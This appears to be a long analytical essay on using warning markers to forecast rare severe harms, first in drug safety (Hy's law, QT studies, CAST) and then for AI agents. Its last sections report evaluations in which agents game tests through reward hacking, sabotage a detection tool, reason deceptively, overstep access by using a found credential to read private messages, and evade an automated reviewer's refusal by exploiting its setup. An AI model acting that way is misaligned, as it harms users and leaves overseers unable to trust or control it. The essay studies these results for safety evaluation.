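Tolvaptan is the best-documented later test of whether monitoring can work. In its trials for inherited kidney disease, three of the 2,743 people who took the drug became Hy's law cases, which gives a forecast of about 1 fatal liver injury per 9,000 patients. All three were in the first main trial or its extension, before doctors began testing monthly. A forecast based only on patients in that trial and its extension would be higher, and more relevant to people whose doctors seldom test them.

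The FDA approved tolvaptan for this disease only with a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of required safety measures. Every American who takes it for the disease must enrol. Doctors test the patient's liver before treatment, after two and four weeks, monthly until 18 months, and every three months after that.

*Five years of post-marketing liver safety data* covers 10,879 people who first took tolvaptan between May 2018 and February 2023. The manufacturer's safety team confirmed four serious and potentially fatal liver injuries, including one Hy's law case. All four patients recovered after stopping the drug, and the team attributed no deaths or transplants to liver injury from tolvaptan.

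This is a good result for the patients, but weak evidence about the forecast. A rate of 1 in 9,000 would produce an average of about 1.2 severe injuries among 10,879 people, with a 30 percent chance of none even if monitoring did nothing. Only 45 percent of the patients had taken the drug for more than a year. If the forecast is based on years of treatment instead of the number of patients, the expected number of injuries falls to 0.5 and the chance of none rises to about 62 percent. About 27,000 patients with as much treatment as those in the trials would have to avoid severe injury before the forecast began to look wrong.

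The number of Hy's law cases is more informative. At the trial rate, about 12 of the 10,879 patients would have met Hy's law, or 5 after adjusting for their shorter treatment. The safety team confirmed one case, though monthly tests may well have prevented several others.

Some cases may be missing, though. Of the 82 patients with possible severe injury, 31 had no enzyme results on record and 33 had no reported outcome. Three of the 82 had received liver transplants. The safety team judged all three transplants unrelated to tolvaptan, which is plausible because the kidney disease can also fill the liver with cysts. One patient was already on a transplant list, but the team had no information about why another needed a transplant. If tolvaptan had caused one of the three, the observed rate would be about 1 in 11,000, close to the forecast.

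### Opposite decisions on tolebrutinib

In 2022, FDA partly halted late-stage trials of tolebrutinib, Sanofi's multiple sclerosis drug, to review reports of liver injury, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sanofi, Corcept surprised by FDA rejections for MS, Cushing's syndrome drugs*. With six Hy's law cases among about 2,700 patients, the predicted rate of fatal liver injury was 1 in 4,500. The observed rate was 1 in 2,700, since one of those patients needed a transplant and died. In its letter refusing approval, FDA (2025) called the risk of severe injury "substantial and unusually high" for a drug in development.

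The European Commission approved the same drug on 19 June 2026 under the name Cenrifki. The European Medicines Agency concluded that doctors could manage the liver risk by detecting injuries early and monitoring patients closely. It also noted that people with progressive multiple sclerosis had few other treatments.

Whether the liver risk was acceptable also depended on how much the drug helped. In the main trial, disability worsened in 22.6 percent of patients on tolebrutinib and 30.7 percent on placebo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HERCULES Phase 3 Trial Links Microglial Inhibition to Slowed MS Disability*. If the same rates held for 10,000 similar people taking the drug, about 800 fewer would get worse than on placebo, and two to four would die or need a transplant. Many patients might accept that risk for that benefit.

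FDA doubted that the benefit was so widely shared. BioSpace's *Sanofi’s MS Drug Tripped Up by Toxicities, Unclear Benefit, Rejection Letter Reveals* describes an analysis suggesting that patients with active disease accounted for most of the benefit, and these patients already had approved treatments. FDA thought the benefit for patients without active disease was too uncertain to justify even a few deaths.

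The regulators also disagreed about monitoring. *Tolebrutinib liver safety* (Giovannoni, 2026), an open letter asking FDA to reconsider, reports that 5 of 2,006 patients became Hy's law cases before weekly tests began, compared with 1 of 920 afterwards. At the earlier rate, 920 patients would have had 2.3 cases on average, and chance alone would have produced one or none about a third of the time. Giovannoni, a neurologist who helped run the main trial, agrees that the difference could be due to chance.

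Giovannoni's stronger argument is that all six injuries began within the first 90 days, so patients would need intensive testing for only about three months. One patient's ALT rose from 1.6 to 13 times ULN between week 4 and week 5, and a monthly test would have missed the start of the injury. But an enzyme level that can rise eightfold in a week could also become dangerous between weekly tests, and he accepts that monitoring would not prevent every severe injury.

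### How much protection monitoring can provide

The value of monitoring depends on how many patients have every test. Suppose weekly tests prevent 80 percent of severe tolebrutinib injuries in patients who have every test, and none in other patients. If 70 percent of patients have every test, the reduction is 56 percent, and the forecast falls from 1 in 4,500 to about 1 in 10,000. If everyone has every test, it falls to about 1 in 22,500.

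Persuading doctors is unlikely to achieve that, as the troglitazone letters showed. Even compulsory programmes can fall short. Giovannoni cites insurance data showing that many patients on bosentan missed some of their mandatory monthly tests. For tolebrutinib, he proposes giving patients one week's tablets at a time for the first 12 weeks. The pharmacy would release the next week's supply only after an acceptable liver test result, so a patient who missed a test would run out of the drug.

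This would suit a drug whose injuries begin early and give at least a week's warning. It would have been much less practical for troglitazone, whose injuries sometimes began after two years. It also burdens people with limited mobility, who might need a nurse to visit them at home every week.

Refusing or withdrawing a drug is easier to justify when patients have a good alternative. Bromfenac and troglitazone had safer competitors, so patients lost little when the manufacturers withdrew them. If patients have no other treatment, refusing the drug can also harm them, and compulsory monitoring may be better even if it prevents only some of the injuries. A label limit on length of use, like bromfenac's, is the weakest choice when the patients most likely to want the drug need it for longer.

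### Injuries that Hy's law misses

The experimental antiviral fialuridine shows how a drug can kill without first producing a typical Hy's law case. It disabled the mitochondria, which use oxygen to produce a cell's energy, and patients' blood became dangerously acidic. A cell running out of energy may not leak much ALT at first. The FDA warned in 2009 that drugs that damage mitochondria may not cause early signs of liver injury.

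Perhexiline, a heart drug sold in Europe, injured some patients' livers within months of starting treatment. Under the microscope, the damage looked like alcoholic cirrhosis. FDA did not approve perhexiline, but it learned of the danger from European patients, not from a signal in trials.

In March 2026, FDA linked eight deaths to avacopan, a drug for inflamed blood vessels. BioSpace's *FDA Ties Amgen’s Rare Inflammatory Disease Drug to Eight Deaths* reports that trials had shown liver toxicity before the drug's approval in 2021, and that the label described it. FDA considered the deaths and the loss of small bile ducts, known as vanishing bile duct syndrome, to be new. BioSpace's *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request* reports that 20 patients in Japan also died after taking the drug, most from causes related to this syndrome.

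Hy's law is poorly suited to this danger because the syndrome is a cholestatic injury. The main trial was also small, with just over 330 patients. Even if all of them had taken avacopan and none had become a Hy's law case, the trial would have ruled out only severe injury rates above about 1 in 1,100.

Regulators have since moved against avacopan, only partly because of the liver injuries. BioSpace's *Amgen continues to defend Tavneos as global regulatory pressure mounts* reports that FDA formally proposed withdrawing the drug's approval in April 2026 and that the manufacturer, Amgen, is contesting this. FDA objected that the company that ran the main trial had reassessed the results of nine patients after the data were supposed to be final. The European Union revoked its authorisation in August (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). Health Canada's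 *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* attributes the drug's removal in Canada to insufficient evidence of benefit. These decisions show that regulators may stop accepting a liver risk when a drug's benefit is in doubt, but they do not test Hy's law.

### Admilparant before and after unblinding

It is hard to tell whether a drug caused liver injuries while its trial is still blinded. In early October 2026, BioSpace reported that in May Bristol Myers Squibb had changed the trial protocols for admilparant, its experimental drug for lung scarring, after several liver injuries, including one in a patient who died of multiple organ failure. Most of the injuries were mild and temporary, and many had another possible cause. The company did not know whether the patient who died had taken admilparant or placebo. An independent committee that could see the treatment groups recommended continuing.

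The company released the first results on 12 October. The lower dose slowed the loss of lung function, but the higher dose did not do so convincingly. The patient who died had been taking the higher dose, although a review committee considered the drug an unlikely cause, according to BioSpace's *BMS’ Phase 3 win for lung drug clouded by high-dose miss*. The company described the drug as well tolerated but published no liver results.

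Knowing which group the patient was in adds only a little. The trial had three equal groups, two on admilparant and one on placebo, so a death unrelated to treatment would have been twice as likely to occur on admilparant as on placebo. A useful forecast would require the number of confirmed Hy's law cases in each group, and knowing whether ALT rose more often on the drug would also help. If none of the roughly 840 people who took admilparant, out of 1,255 in the trial, became a Hy's law case, the upper bound on the rate of severe injury would still be about 1 in 2,800.

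### Why nobody has found a false positive

By 2009 FDA still knew of no false positive, meaning a harmless drug that had produced Hy's law cases. This is encouraging because FDA sees the trial data for a great many drugs. But to become a known false positive, a drug must produce the signal, reach the market anyway, and then be taken by enough people without causing severe injury. Producing the signal makes a drug less likely to reach the market.

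Suppose 20 drugs produce Hy's law cases and 5 of them are harmless. Regulators and companies stop 16 of the 20, without being able to tell which are harmless. There is a 28 percent chance that the 4 remaining drugs are all dangerous. The signal would then appear to have a perfect record, although 5 of the 20 signals were false.

FDA's examples are also few. It named four drugs that had at least two Hy's Law cases and went on to cause severe injury: dilevalol, bromfenac, troglitazone and ximelagatran. If half of all drugs with such a signal were harmless, four chosen at random would all be dangerous about 6 percent of the time. These four were not chosen at random, because dangerous drugs attract more investigation. Searching the old trials of withdrawn drugs for jaundiced patients will find the rule's successes, but finding its false alarms would require the same search in the trials of drugs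 that remained on the market.

A harmless drug that does reach the market is also hard to recognise. If the forecast is 1 severe injury per 10,000 people, about 30,000 people must take the drug without a severe injury before the forecast becomes doubtful, and someone has to investigate any liver failures among them. Monitoring makes this harder still, because if tolvaptan never causes a death, the signal may have been false or the blood tests may have prevented deaths.

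*Severe Acute Liver Injury After Hepatotoxic Medication Initiation in Real-World Data* (Torgersen, Mezochow and colleagues, 2024) used the medical records of 7.9 million US veterans who had started any of 194 drugs with published reports of liver injury. The researchers counted patients admitted to hospital with either the Hy's law blood results or both raised bilirubin and slow clotting, excluding those diagnosed with another cause. Two specialists checked a random sample of 75 admissions and thought a drug might have caused or contributed to 57 of them.

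A count of published cases is a poor guide to a drug's danger. In these results, 11 of the 17 drugs with at least 5 admissions per 10,000 years of treatment were not in the highest danger category based on published cases, while 8 of the 42 drugs with the lowest admission rates were in that category. A widely used drug can accumulate many published cases even if the risk to each user is small.

The same method could test part of a Hy's law forecast much sooner than counting deaths could, because Hy's law cases should be about ten times as common as deaths. Researchers would have to allow for mildly jaundiced patients who never go to hospital, and convert rates per year of treatment into rates per user. For the antibiotic amoxicillin-clavulanate, the study found 5.4 admissions per 10,000 years of treatment but only about 1 per 43,000 people who started it, because most courses are short.

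Drugs that few people take are a harder problem. Even with two decades of records, Torgersen and colleagues had too few cases or too little treatment time to estimate a precise rate for 91 of the 194 drugs. A new drug for a rare disease would usually have far fewer users, and a drug that regulators refused to approve would have none.

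## What makes a warning marker usable: lessons from heart drugs

Hy's law works because a fairly common, survivable injury precedes a rare, fatal one. Doctors have looked for similar warnings in the heart. One, a change in the electrocardiogram, has helped regulators keep dangerous drugs off the market but also raises many false alarms. Another was extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors tested drugs that suppressed these beats but killed patients.

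### The QT interval and torsades de pointes

The ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, contract when an electrical impulse reaches them. Their cells must then reset before the next beat. The QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG) runs from the start of the impulse in the ventricles to the end of this reset, and usually lasts about 400 milliseconds (ms).

Heart cells reset by releasing potassium, partly through a channel called hERG. A drug that blocks hERG delays the reset and lengthens the QT interval. Sodium and calcium keep flowing into the cell and can trigger an extra beat before the cell has recovered. In a few patients, these extra beats start a fast, abnormal rhythm called torsades de pointes. It usually stops on its own but can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart no longer pumps blood. *Drug-induced torsades de pointes* reports an incidence of about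 3 to 160 cases per million people a year and a death rate of 10 to 20 percent.

According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, doctors in Maryland recognised torsades in 1989 in a patient taking the allergy medicine terfenadine. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* lists terfenadine and the stomach drug cisapride among at least four drugs that left the market between 1997 and 2001 because of torsades.

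Counting heart problems among users helped little. *Systematic review*, an article on cisapride and similar drugs, describes a study of almost 37,000 people who took cisapride. The study found no clear excess of serious rhythm disorders, but the confidence interval ran from one-fifth to almost ten times the normal risk.

### How a QT study works

Torsades rarely appears in trials, even of drugs that clearly cause it, so regulators ask companies to measure the QT interval instead. The method comes from the ICH guideline *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), usually known as E14. In a "thorough QT study", healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo, or a medicine known to lengthen QT by about 5 ms. If the study can't detect the known medicine's effect, it could also have missed an effect of the new drug. Some volunteers take much more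 than the normal dose of the new drug, if that is safe, because kidney disease or another medicine could raise the drug's level in a patient's blood.

The QT interval shortens when the heart beats faster, so analysts correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc. Fridericia's formula divides QT by the cube root of the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats per minute, the beats are 0.8 seconds apart, and a QT of 360 ms becomes a QTc of 388 ms. Bazett's older formula uses the square root and gives 402 ms. That gap is nearly three times the 5 ms effect the study is meant to detect. Bazett's formula also overcorrects at high heart rates, so a drug that only speeds up the heart can seem to lengthen QTc.

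Analysts compare the average QTc on the drug and on placebo at each time point and take the largest difference. The study is negative if the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is below 10 ms, which gives reasonable assurance that the true average effect is no more than about 5 ms. If the largest difference is 6 ms with a standard error of 2 ms, the upper bound is 6 + 1.645 × 2 = 9.3 ms, and the study is negative. If the standard error is 3 ms, the bound is 10.9 ms, and the study is positive. Imprecision therefore makes a negative result less likely, whereas with Hy's law a small trial is more likely to find no cases and can look reassuring.

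ICH based the threshold on experience. Drugs that lengthen QT by about 5 ms or less do not appear to cause torsades, though the risk may be too small to detect. The evidence is inconclusive for drugs that lengthen it by 5 to 20 ms, and those that lengthen it by more than 20 ms are substantially more likely to cause arrhythmias.

If a study is positive, the drug is not necessarily dangerous, but doctors should take more ECGs in later trials and look for patients whose QTc exceeds 500 ms or rises by more than 60 ms. These patients are the closest counterpart to Hy's law cases, but E14 has no ratio for predicting torsades from their number.

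### Why a longer QT interval is often harmless

*Drug-induced torsades de pointes* cites an estimate that the risk rises by 5 to 7 percent for every extra 10 ms. At that rate, a 20 ms increase would raise the risk by only 10 to 14 percent, which is hard to reconcile with ICH's warning about such drugs. The estimate is an average, and the effect probably varies widely between drugs.

One reason for these differences is that some drugs block several channels. Strauss, in *Update on the New ICH E14/S7B Q&As*, explains that a drug can block hERG and also reduce the flow of sodium or calcium that triggers the extra beats. Such a drug may lengthen QT without causing torsades. The heart drug verapamil is a potent hERG blocker but does not cause torsades. Other drugs lengthen QT through the nerves that control the heart, without acting directly on its channels.

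Torsades is also more likely in patients with low blood potassium, heart failure or some inherited ion channel defects, and E14 advises companies to exclude people with such risks from early studies.

ICH intended the QT study to identify drugs that needed closer monitoring, but companies often abandon a drug after a positive result. Strauss, an FDA scientist who led ICH's working group on the subject, reports that 19 percent of the QT studies FDA received between 2016 and 2020 found that the drug lengthened the QT interval. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* reports that no new drug was withdrawn for delaying the heart's reset between 2005 and at least 2021. The lack of withdrawals suggests that few dangerous drugs passed the tests, but it doesn't show how many of the abandoned drugs were dangerous.

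### Testing several channels at once

In 2013, researchers from regulators, companies and universities began developing the Comprehensive *In Vitro* Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) to distinguish dangerous QT lengthening from the harmless kind. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* describes four steps:

- Laboratories measure how strongly the drug blocks the hERG, sodium and calcium currents.
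- A computer model of a human heart cell combines these measurements to predict the risk of torsades.
- Researchers test the drug on human heart cells grown from stem cells.
- Doctors examine the ECGs of people in the first human trials.

A test of hERG alone would give the same result for two drugs that block it equally, but CiPA can assign a lower risk to the one that also blocks the sodium and calcium currents.

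In *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction*, Li, Ridder and colleagues (2018) tested the computer model because they considered the ICH guidelines sensitive but not specific. CiPA's developers chose only 28 drugs, in three risk groups, to build and check their models. A model that correctly identified six high-risk drugs it had not seen before could still miss up to 39 percent of such drugs. The choice of ion channels also matters. In a study described in *Ventricular voltage‐gated ion channels*, four channels gave good predictions, but an analysis of three wrongly classified a high-risk drug as safe.

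ICH approved revised guidance on 20 August 2026, and the FDA published it in October as *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026). The 10 ms threshold remains, but companies can now replace the standard hERG test or the animal QT study with another laboratory or computer test if they have shown that it is suitable for that purpose. The guidance also recommends measuring QT during general animal toxicity studies where feasible, which would reduce the number of animals used.

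Models that predict torsades, such as CiPA's, remain an optional follow-up for drugs that have already shown an effect. FDA accepts their results only alongside other evidence. Developers must disclose how the model works, test it on drugs they did not use to build it, and show how errors in laboratory measurements affect its predictions.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that begin in the ventricles. These patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing them would save lives.

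The trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with 4,400 patients planned, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms.

Doctors first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine openly, to find a drug that suppressed the extra beats. If one did, they randomly assigned the patient to continue it or take a placebo in a double-blind comparison. By 30 March 1989, the trial had recruited 2,309 patients, of whom 1,727 had responded to a drug and entered the comparison (*Preliminary report*, 1989). This design favoured the drugs, because it included only patients whose marker had improved.

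In April 1989, the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them had died. The final counts, after an average of ten months, were:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Overall, 8.3 percent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 percent on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmic deaths were 2.6 times as common on the drugs. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives a ratio of 3.6, but *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, by Pratt and Moye, identifies that figure as preliminary. Trials stopped early because of a large difference tend to overstate the difference.

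The investigators continued testing moricizine and changed the entry rules to recruit patients at higher risk. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it. Longer treatment showed no benefit.

A small trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how a marker can hide this kind of harm. Cowley and colleagues randomly assigned 95 people with suspected heart attacks to lorcainide or placebo. After six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with ECG recordings had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 people assigned to lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* criticises the investigators for calling lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic drug based on recordings that excluded patients who had died.

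### Why suppressing a predictor can fail

A marker can predict death without causing it if both have the same cause. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 heart attack survivors have large scars on their hearts. Ten percent of those 300 die within a year, compared with 2 percent of the other 700. Extra heartbeats occur in 80 percent of people with large scars and 20 percent of the rest. Of the 380 people with extra beats, about 27 die, or 7 percent. Of the 620 without them, about 17 die, or 3 percent. People with extra beats are more than twice as likely to die, but suppressing the beats would not prevent any of the 44 deaths, because the scars would remain.

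A drug can also cause harm that the marker does not measure. If treatment removed every extra beat but added 3 percentage points to the risk of death in the 380 people who took it, about 11 more would die. The CAST drugs slow the spread of impulses through the heart by blocking sodium channels. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the extra deaths to scarred heart muscle and muscle still short of blood. Slowed impulses can circle around these damaged areas and start a fatal rhythm, though CAST's investigators said they did not know the mechanism.

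*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for this situation, in which a treatment improves a marker and better marker values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. Doctors could still use extra beats to help identify which untreated patients were at risk, but not to tell whether a drug had made a patient safer.

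### Six conditions for a usable marker

*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* gives two broad reasons why markers fail to predict outcomes: unreliable measurement and a weak causal link. The liver and heart examples suggest a longer list of conditions:

| Condition | Hy's law cases | QT lengthening | Extra beats after a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker lies on the causal path to the severe event | Mostly, for liver-cell injury | Partly; sodium and calcium currents also matter | Doubtful; heart damage may cause both |
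| It is much more frequent than the severe event | Yes, about ten times | Yes | Yes |
| Doctors can measure it reliably | Mostly; the cause can be hard to establish | Yes, in a carefully controlled study | Yes, but only in survivors |
| Researchers have checked its progression fraction against real outcomes | Yes for patients, but rarely for individual drugs | No; only broad bands of risk | Only as a predictor in patients, not as a test of treatment |
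| The fraction carries over to new products | Roughly; it may range from a few percent to a third | Poorly; it depends on the drug's other effects | No; the drugs changed the risk |
| Acting on the marker does not break the link | Yes, if doctors stop the drug, though forecasts need adjusting | Usually, if doctors lower the dose or stop the drug | No |

A marker can be useful without meeting every condition. QT lengthening has no reliable progression fraction, but a company can still use it to decide which drugs to investigate further. Forecasting the number of deaths also requires the fourth and fifth conditions, and of these three markers only Hy's law comes close to meeting them.

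The sixth condition depends on how people act on the marker. Chemists can design a drug that does not block hERG channels directly, but it may still lengthen the QT interval by reducing the number of channels that reach the cell's surface. A human QT study can detect this if volunteers take the drug for long enough, because it measures the interval whatever the cause.

Hy's law could fail in a similar way. Suppose a company added an ingredient to a drug that helped the liver excrete bilirubin but did not protect its cells. If this halved Hy's law cases without preventing any deaths, the fraction of cases that end in death would double, but the one-in-ten rule would predict half as many deaths as before. An AI developer could create the same problem by training a model to avoid the behaviour that evaluators count.

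## Choosing an AI behaviour to count, and the evidence that it foretells worse

To build something like Hy's law for AI, an evaluator has to find a behaviour that warns of disaster, as jaundice warns of fatal liver injury. The best candidates come from AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. During testing, agents may break rules in small ways thousands of times without causing a disaster, so the evaluator needs to know which of these breaches, if any, predict one.

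### Decisions to make before counting

The severe event needs a definition first, because every later choice depends on it. FDA's definition of severe DILI works well because doctors can agree afterwards whether a patient died or received a transplant. "Loss of control" is too vague to allow such agreement. A more usable definition would be an AI agent's unauthorised action that causes lasting harm to people or to another organisation's systems. Investigators would still argue about some cases, but they could settle most from records.

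The milder behaviour should have the same cause as the severe behaviour it is meant to predict. A chatbot's insults to users are probably a poor guide to whether an agent would break into another company's computers. Working around a blocked permission to finish a task is a better candidate, because the same tendency could lead an agent to break in if the obstacle were bigger.

The evaluator must also set a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its current flagship model, describes a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. Another language model reads the agent's written reasoning and assigns the level, so OpenAI can grade tens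 of thousands of tasks. But "strongly object" is much less precise than twice the upper limit of normal, and a different grader might apply it differently.

Evaluators next check for innocent explanations, as doctors check for viral hepatitis and gallstones. The task may be impossible as written, the instructions may conflict, or it may be unclear what the agent is permitted to do. When reviewers of ximelagatran set aside every patient with another possible explanation, they probably discarded real drug injuries. AI evaluators can avoid that mistake by correcting the suspected cause and rerunning the task hundreds of times in a sealed simulation.

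The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran GPT-6 Astra through difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Unclear instructions therefore account for most of the 60 runs, but the 2 runs under the more explicit instructions are harder to excuse.

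Finally, the evaluator has to say what counts as one exposure. If an agent breaks a rule once in every 10,000 steps and takes 200 steps per run, it breaks a rule in about 1 run in 50. Both figures are correct, but the first sounds much safer. A run ten times as long gives the agent ten times as many opportunities to break a rule, so a per-run rate measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones. The FDA asks for the rate of liver problems per year of treatment for a similar reason.

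An exposure could also be a whole deployment, meaning one model released with a particular set of tools and safeguards. This is the right unit if a single flaw could make thousands of copies misbehave together. A thousand runs of one model might then be closer to one observation than to a thousand.

### An illustrative parallel

The comparison below is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it.

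| Element | Liver injury | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Severe event | Death or transplant | Lasting harm from an unauthorised action |
| Common, unspecific sign | ALT or AST above 3 times ULN | Reward hacking |
| Precursor | Hy's law case | Unauthorised action, with concealment or with persistence after an instruction to stop |
| Innocent explanations | Viral hepatitis, gallstones, another drug | Impossible task, conflicting instructions, grading error |
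| One exposure | A person treated for long enough | A run with stated tools, time limit and safeguards |
| Comparison group | Placebo | An earlier model on the same tasks |

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the task is graded instead of doing the task. For example, an agent might alter a test so that faulty code passes. Reward hacking seems common. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, URIBurner's automated summary of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports cheating in 16 percent or more of successful runs on tasks of at least eight hours. The summary may contain errors, so the figure is only a rough guide.

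Reward hacking, like tacrine's effect on liver enzymes, is a nonspecific sign. Most of it produces useless work at worst, and any model trained with an imperfect grader may learn some. Counting reward hacks would therefore flag many models that will never harm anyone.

Also requiring concealment or persistence could make the sign more specific. Jaundice indicates that the liver has little spare capacity left. For an agent, the equivalent of spare capacity is the human supervision and automated controls that can stop a bad action before it causes damage. An agent that hides what it did, or continues after a refusal, has begun to defeat these safeguards.

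The parallel is weak in several places. A jaundiced patient can get worse for weeks after the last dose, whereas an agent's run ends. If milder misbehaviour leads to something worse, the worse behaviour may appear later in the same run, in a different task, or only in the next version of the model. Users also want agents to be persistent, but only in moderation. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour by its coding agents to eagerness to finish and to interpreting the user's permission too broadly.

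The progression fraction also depends on ability. Two agents may try equally often to get past a restriction, but the more capable one will succeed more often. A more capable model could therefore have a higher progression fraction than its predecessor even if it were no more inclined to break rules, a problem that doesn't arise with Hy's Law because livers don't improve in this way from one year to the next.

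### Whether cheating and sabotage share a cause

Anthropic researchers tested the link between mild and severe misbehaviour directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a language model that had completed only its basic training documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real training tasks that they knew were open to cheating, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

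The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its training. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained deceptive reasoning.

This is good evidence that one training process can cause both kinds of behaviour. But the 12 percent is the rate of sabotage in a model that the researchers had deliberately exposed to cheating methods. It is not a progression fraction, which would be the share of cheated tasks that lead to sabotage. The result is similar to finding that a drug which raises enzymes can also cause liver failure.

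The researchers also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Two models could therefore cheat equally often but differ greatly in how often they sabotaged anything, and an evaluator who counted only reward hacks would give both the same forecast.

The sabotage result is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) credits the original demonstration to Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code. After this training, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples said that the insecure code was for a security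 lesson, much as it did when Anthropic gave its model permission to cheat.

Later researchers produced similar effects with bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Another team found that separately trained models had developed similar patterns of internal activity, and used the pattern from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. This suggests a shared cause, but similar activity could come from different components, and researchers have not settled whether it does.

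Replications have given mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein on 12 models with publicly available weights. Only 2 became misaligned consistently across repeated training runs. With so few models, the 95 percent interval for the share affected runs from 2 to 48 percent. Misalignment was concentrated among the largest models, so the low count is less reassuring for the still larger ones that companies sell.

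Another study it cites, by Tice and colleagues, compared models trained on four mixtures of basic data. All four became misaligned after narrow training, including the one with the least misbehaviour beforehand. An evaluator therefore could not have relied on a low count of mild misbehaviour to show that a model would stay well behaved after further training.

The effect may also depend on trivial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the researchers first found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this apparent reversal came from differences in answer length. After they made the lengths similar, they could again switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They concluded that emergent misalignment is real but more brittle than earlier work implied.

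Some of the variation may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question, measured before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If this also holds for agents, evaluators might be able to identify vulnerable areas before any misbehaviour appears.

Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the measured rate shifts substantially when researchers grade the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual rate also does not distinguish misaligned answers from those of a model that has become less competent. The article proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, alongside ability, and comparing each narrowly trained model with one trained on harmless data. The second model would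 serve much the same purpose as a placebo group.

Together, the experiments make it plausible that cheating and sabotage can have a common cause. They do not establish a ratio like the one in ten of Hy's law, and the mixed replications suggest that any such ratio would vary between models at least as much as the Hy's law ratio varies between drugs.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

OpenAI has published one of the few large counts of both mild and serious misbehaviour on the same tasks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it replayed 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a new final turn for each task, while another language model simulated the tools.

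Astra received level 1 or 2 flags on 13.62 percent of tasks (about 7,400) and Sol on 19.46 percent (about 10,600). Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, none of them at level 4. Astra therefore had about 217 milder flags for every serious one, and Sol had about 145.

If serious misbehaviour were always a fixed share of the total, Astra's 30 percent reduction in mild flags should have come with a similar reduction in serious ones, from 73 to about 51. Serious flags actually fell to 34. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that big about 5 or 6 percent of the time, so we can't tell from these data whether the share is constant. The ratios also compare separate snapshots, and nobody followed a mildly misbehaving agent to see whether it later did something serious.

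A total can hide a type of behaviour that moves in the opposite direction. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one of the level 3 cases that OpenAI describes, Astra found a service's credential and used it to read private messages without permission. The number of flags for credential searches might therefore predict this kind of harm better than the total number of mild flags.

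In a smaller test, an automated reviewer refused an agent's request and OpenAI recorded what the agent did next. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5 percent of runs, mostly by repeating a similar request. In 0.3 percent, it took the more serious step of exploiting a weakness in the reviewer's setup. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. If both of Sol's percentages refer to all runs, about 1 in 17 of its attempts exploited the weakness. This ratio is closer to a progression fraction because both behaviours followed a clear refusal, but OpenAI designed the test to provoke them.

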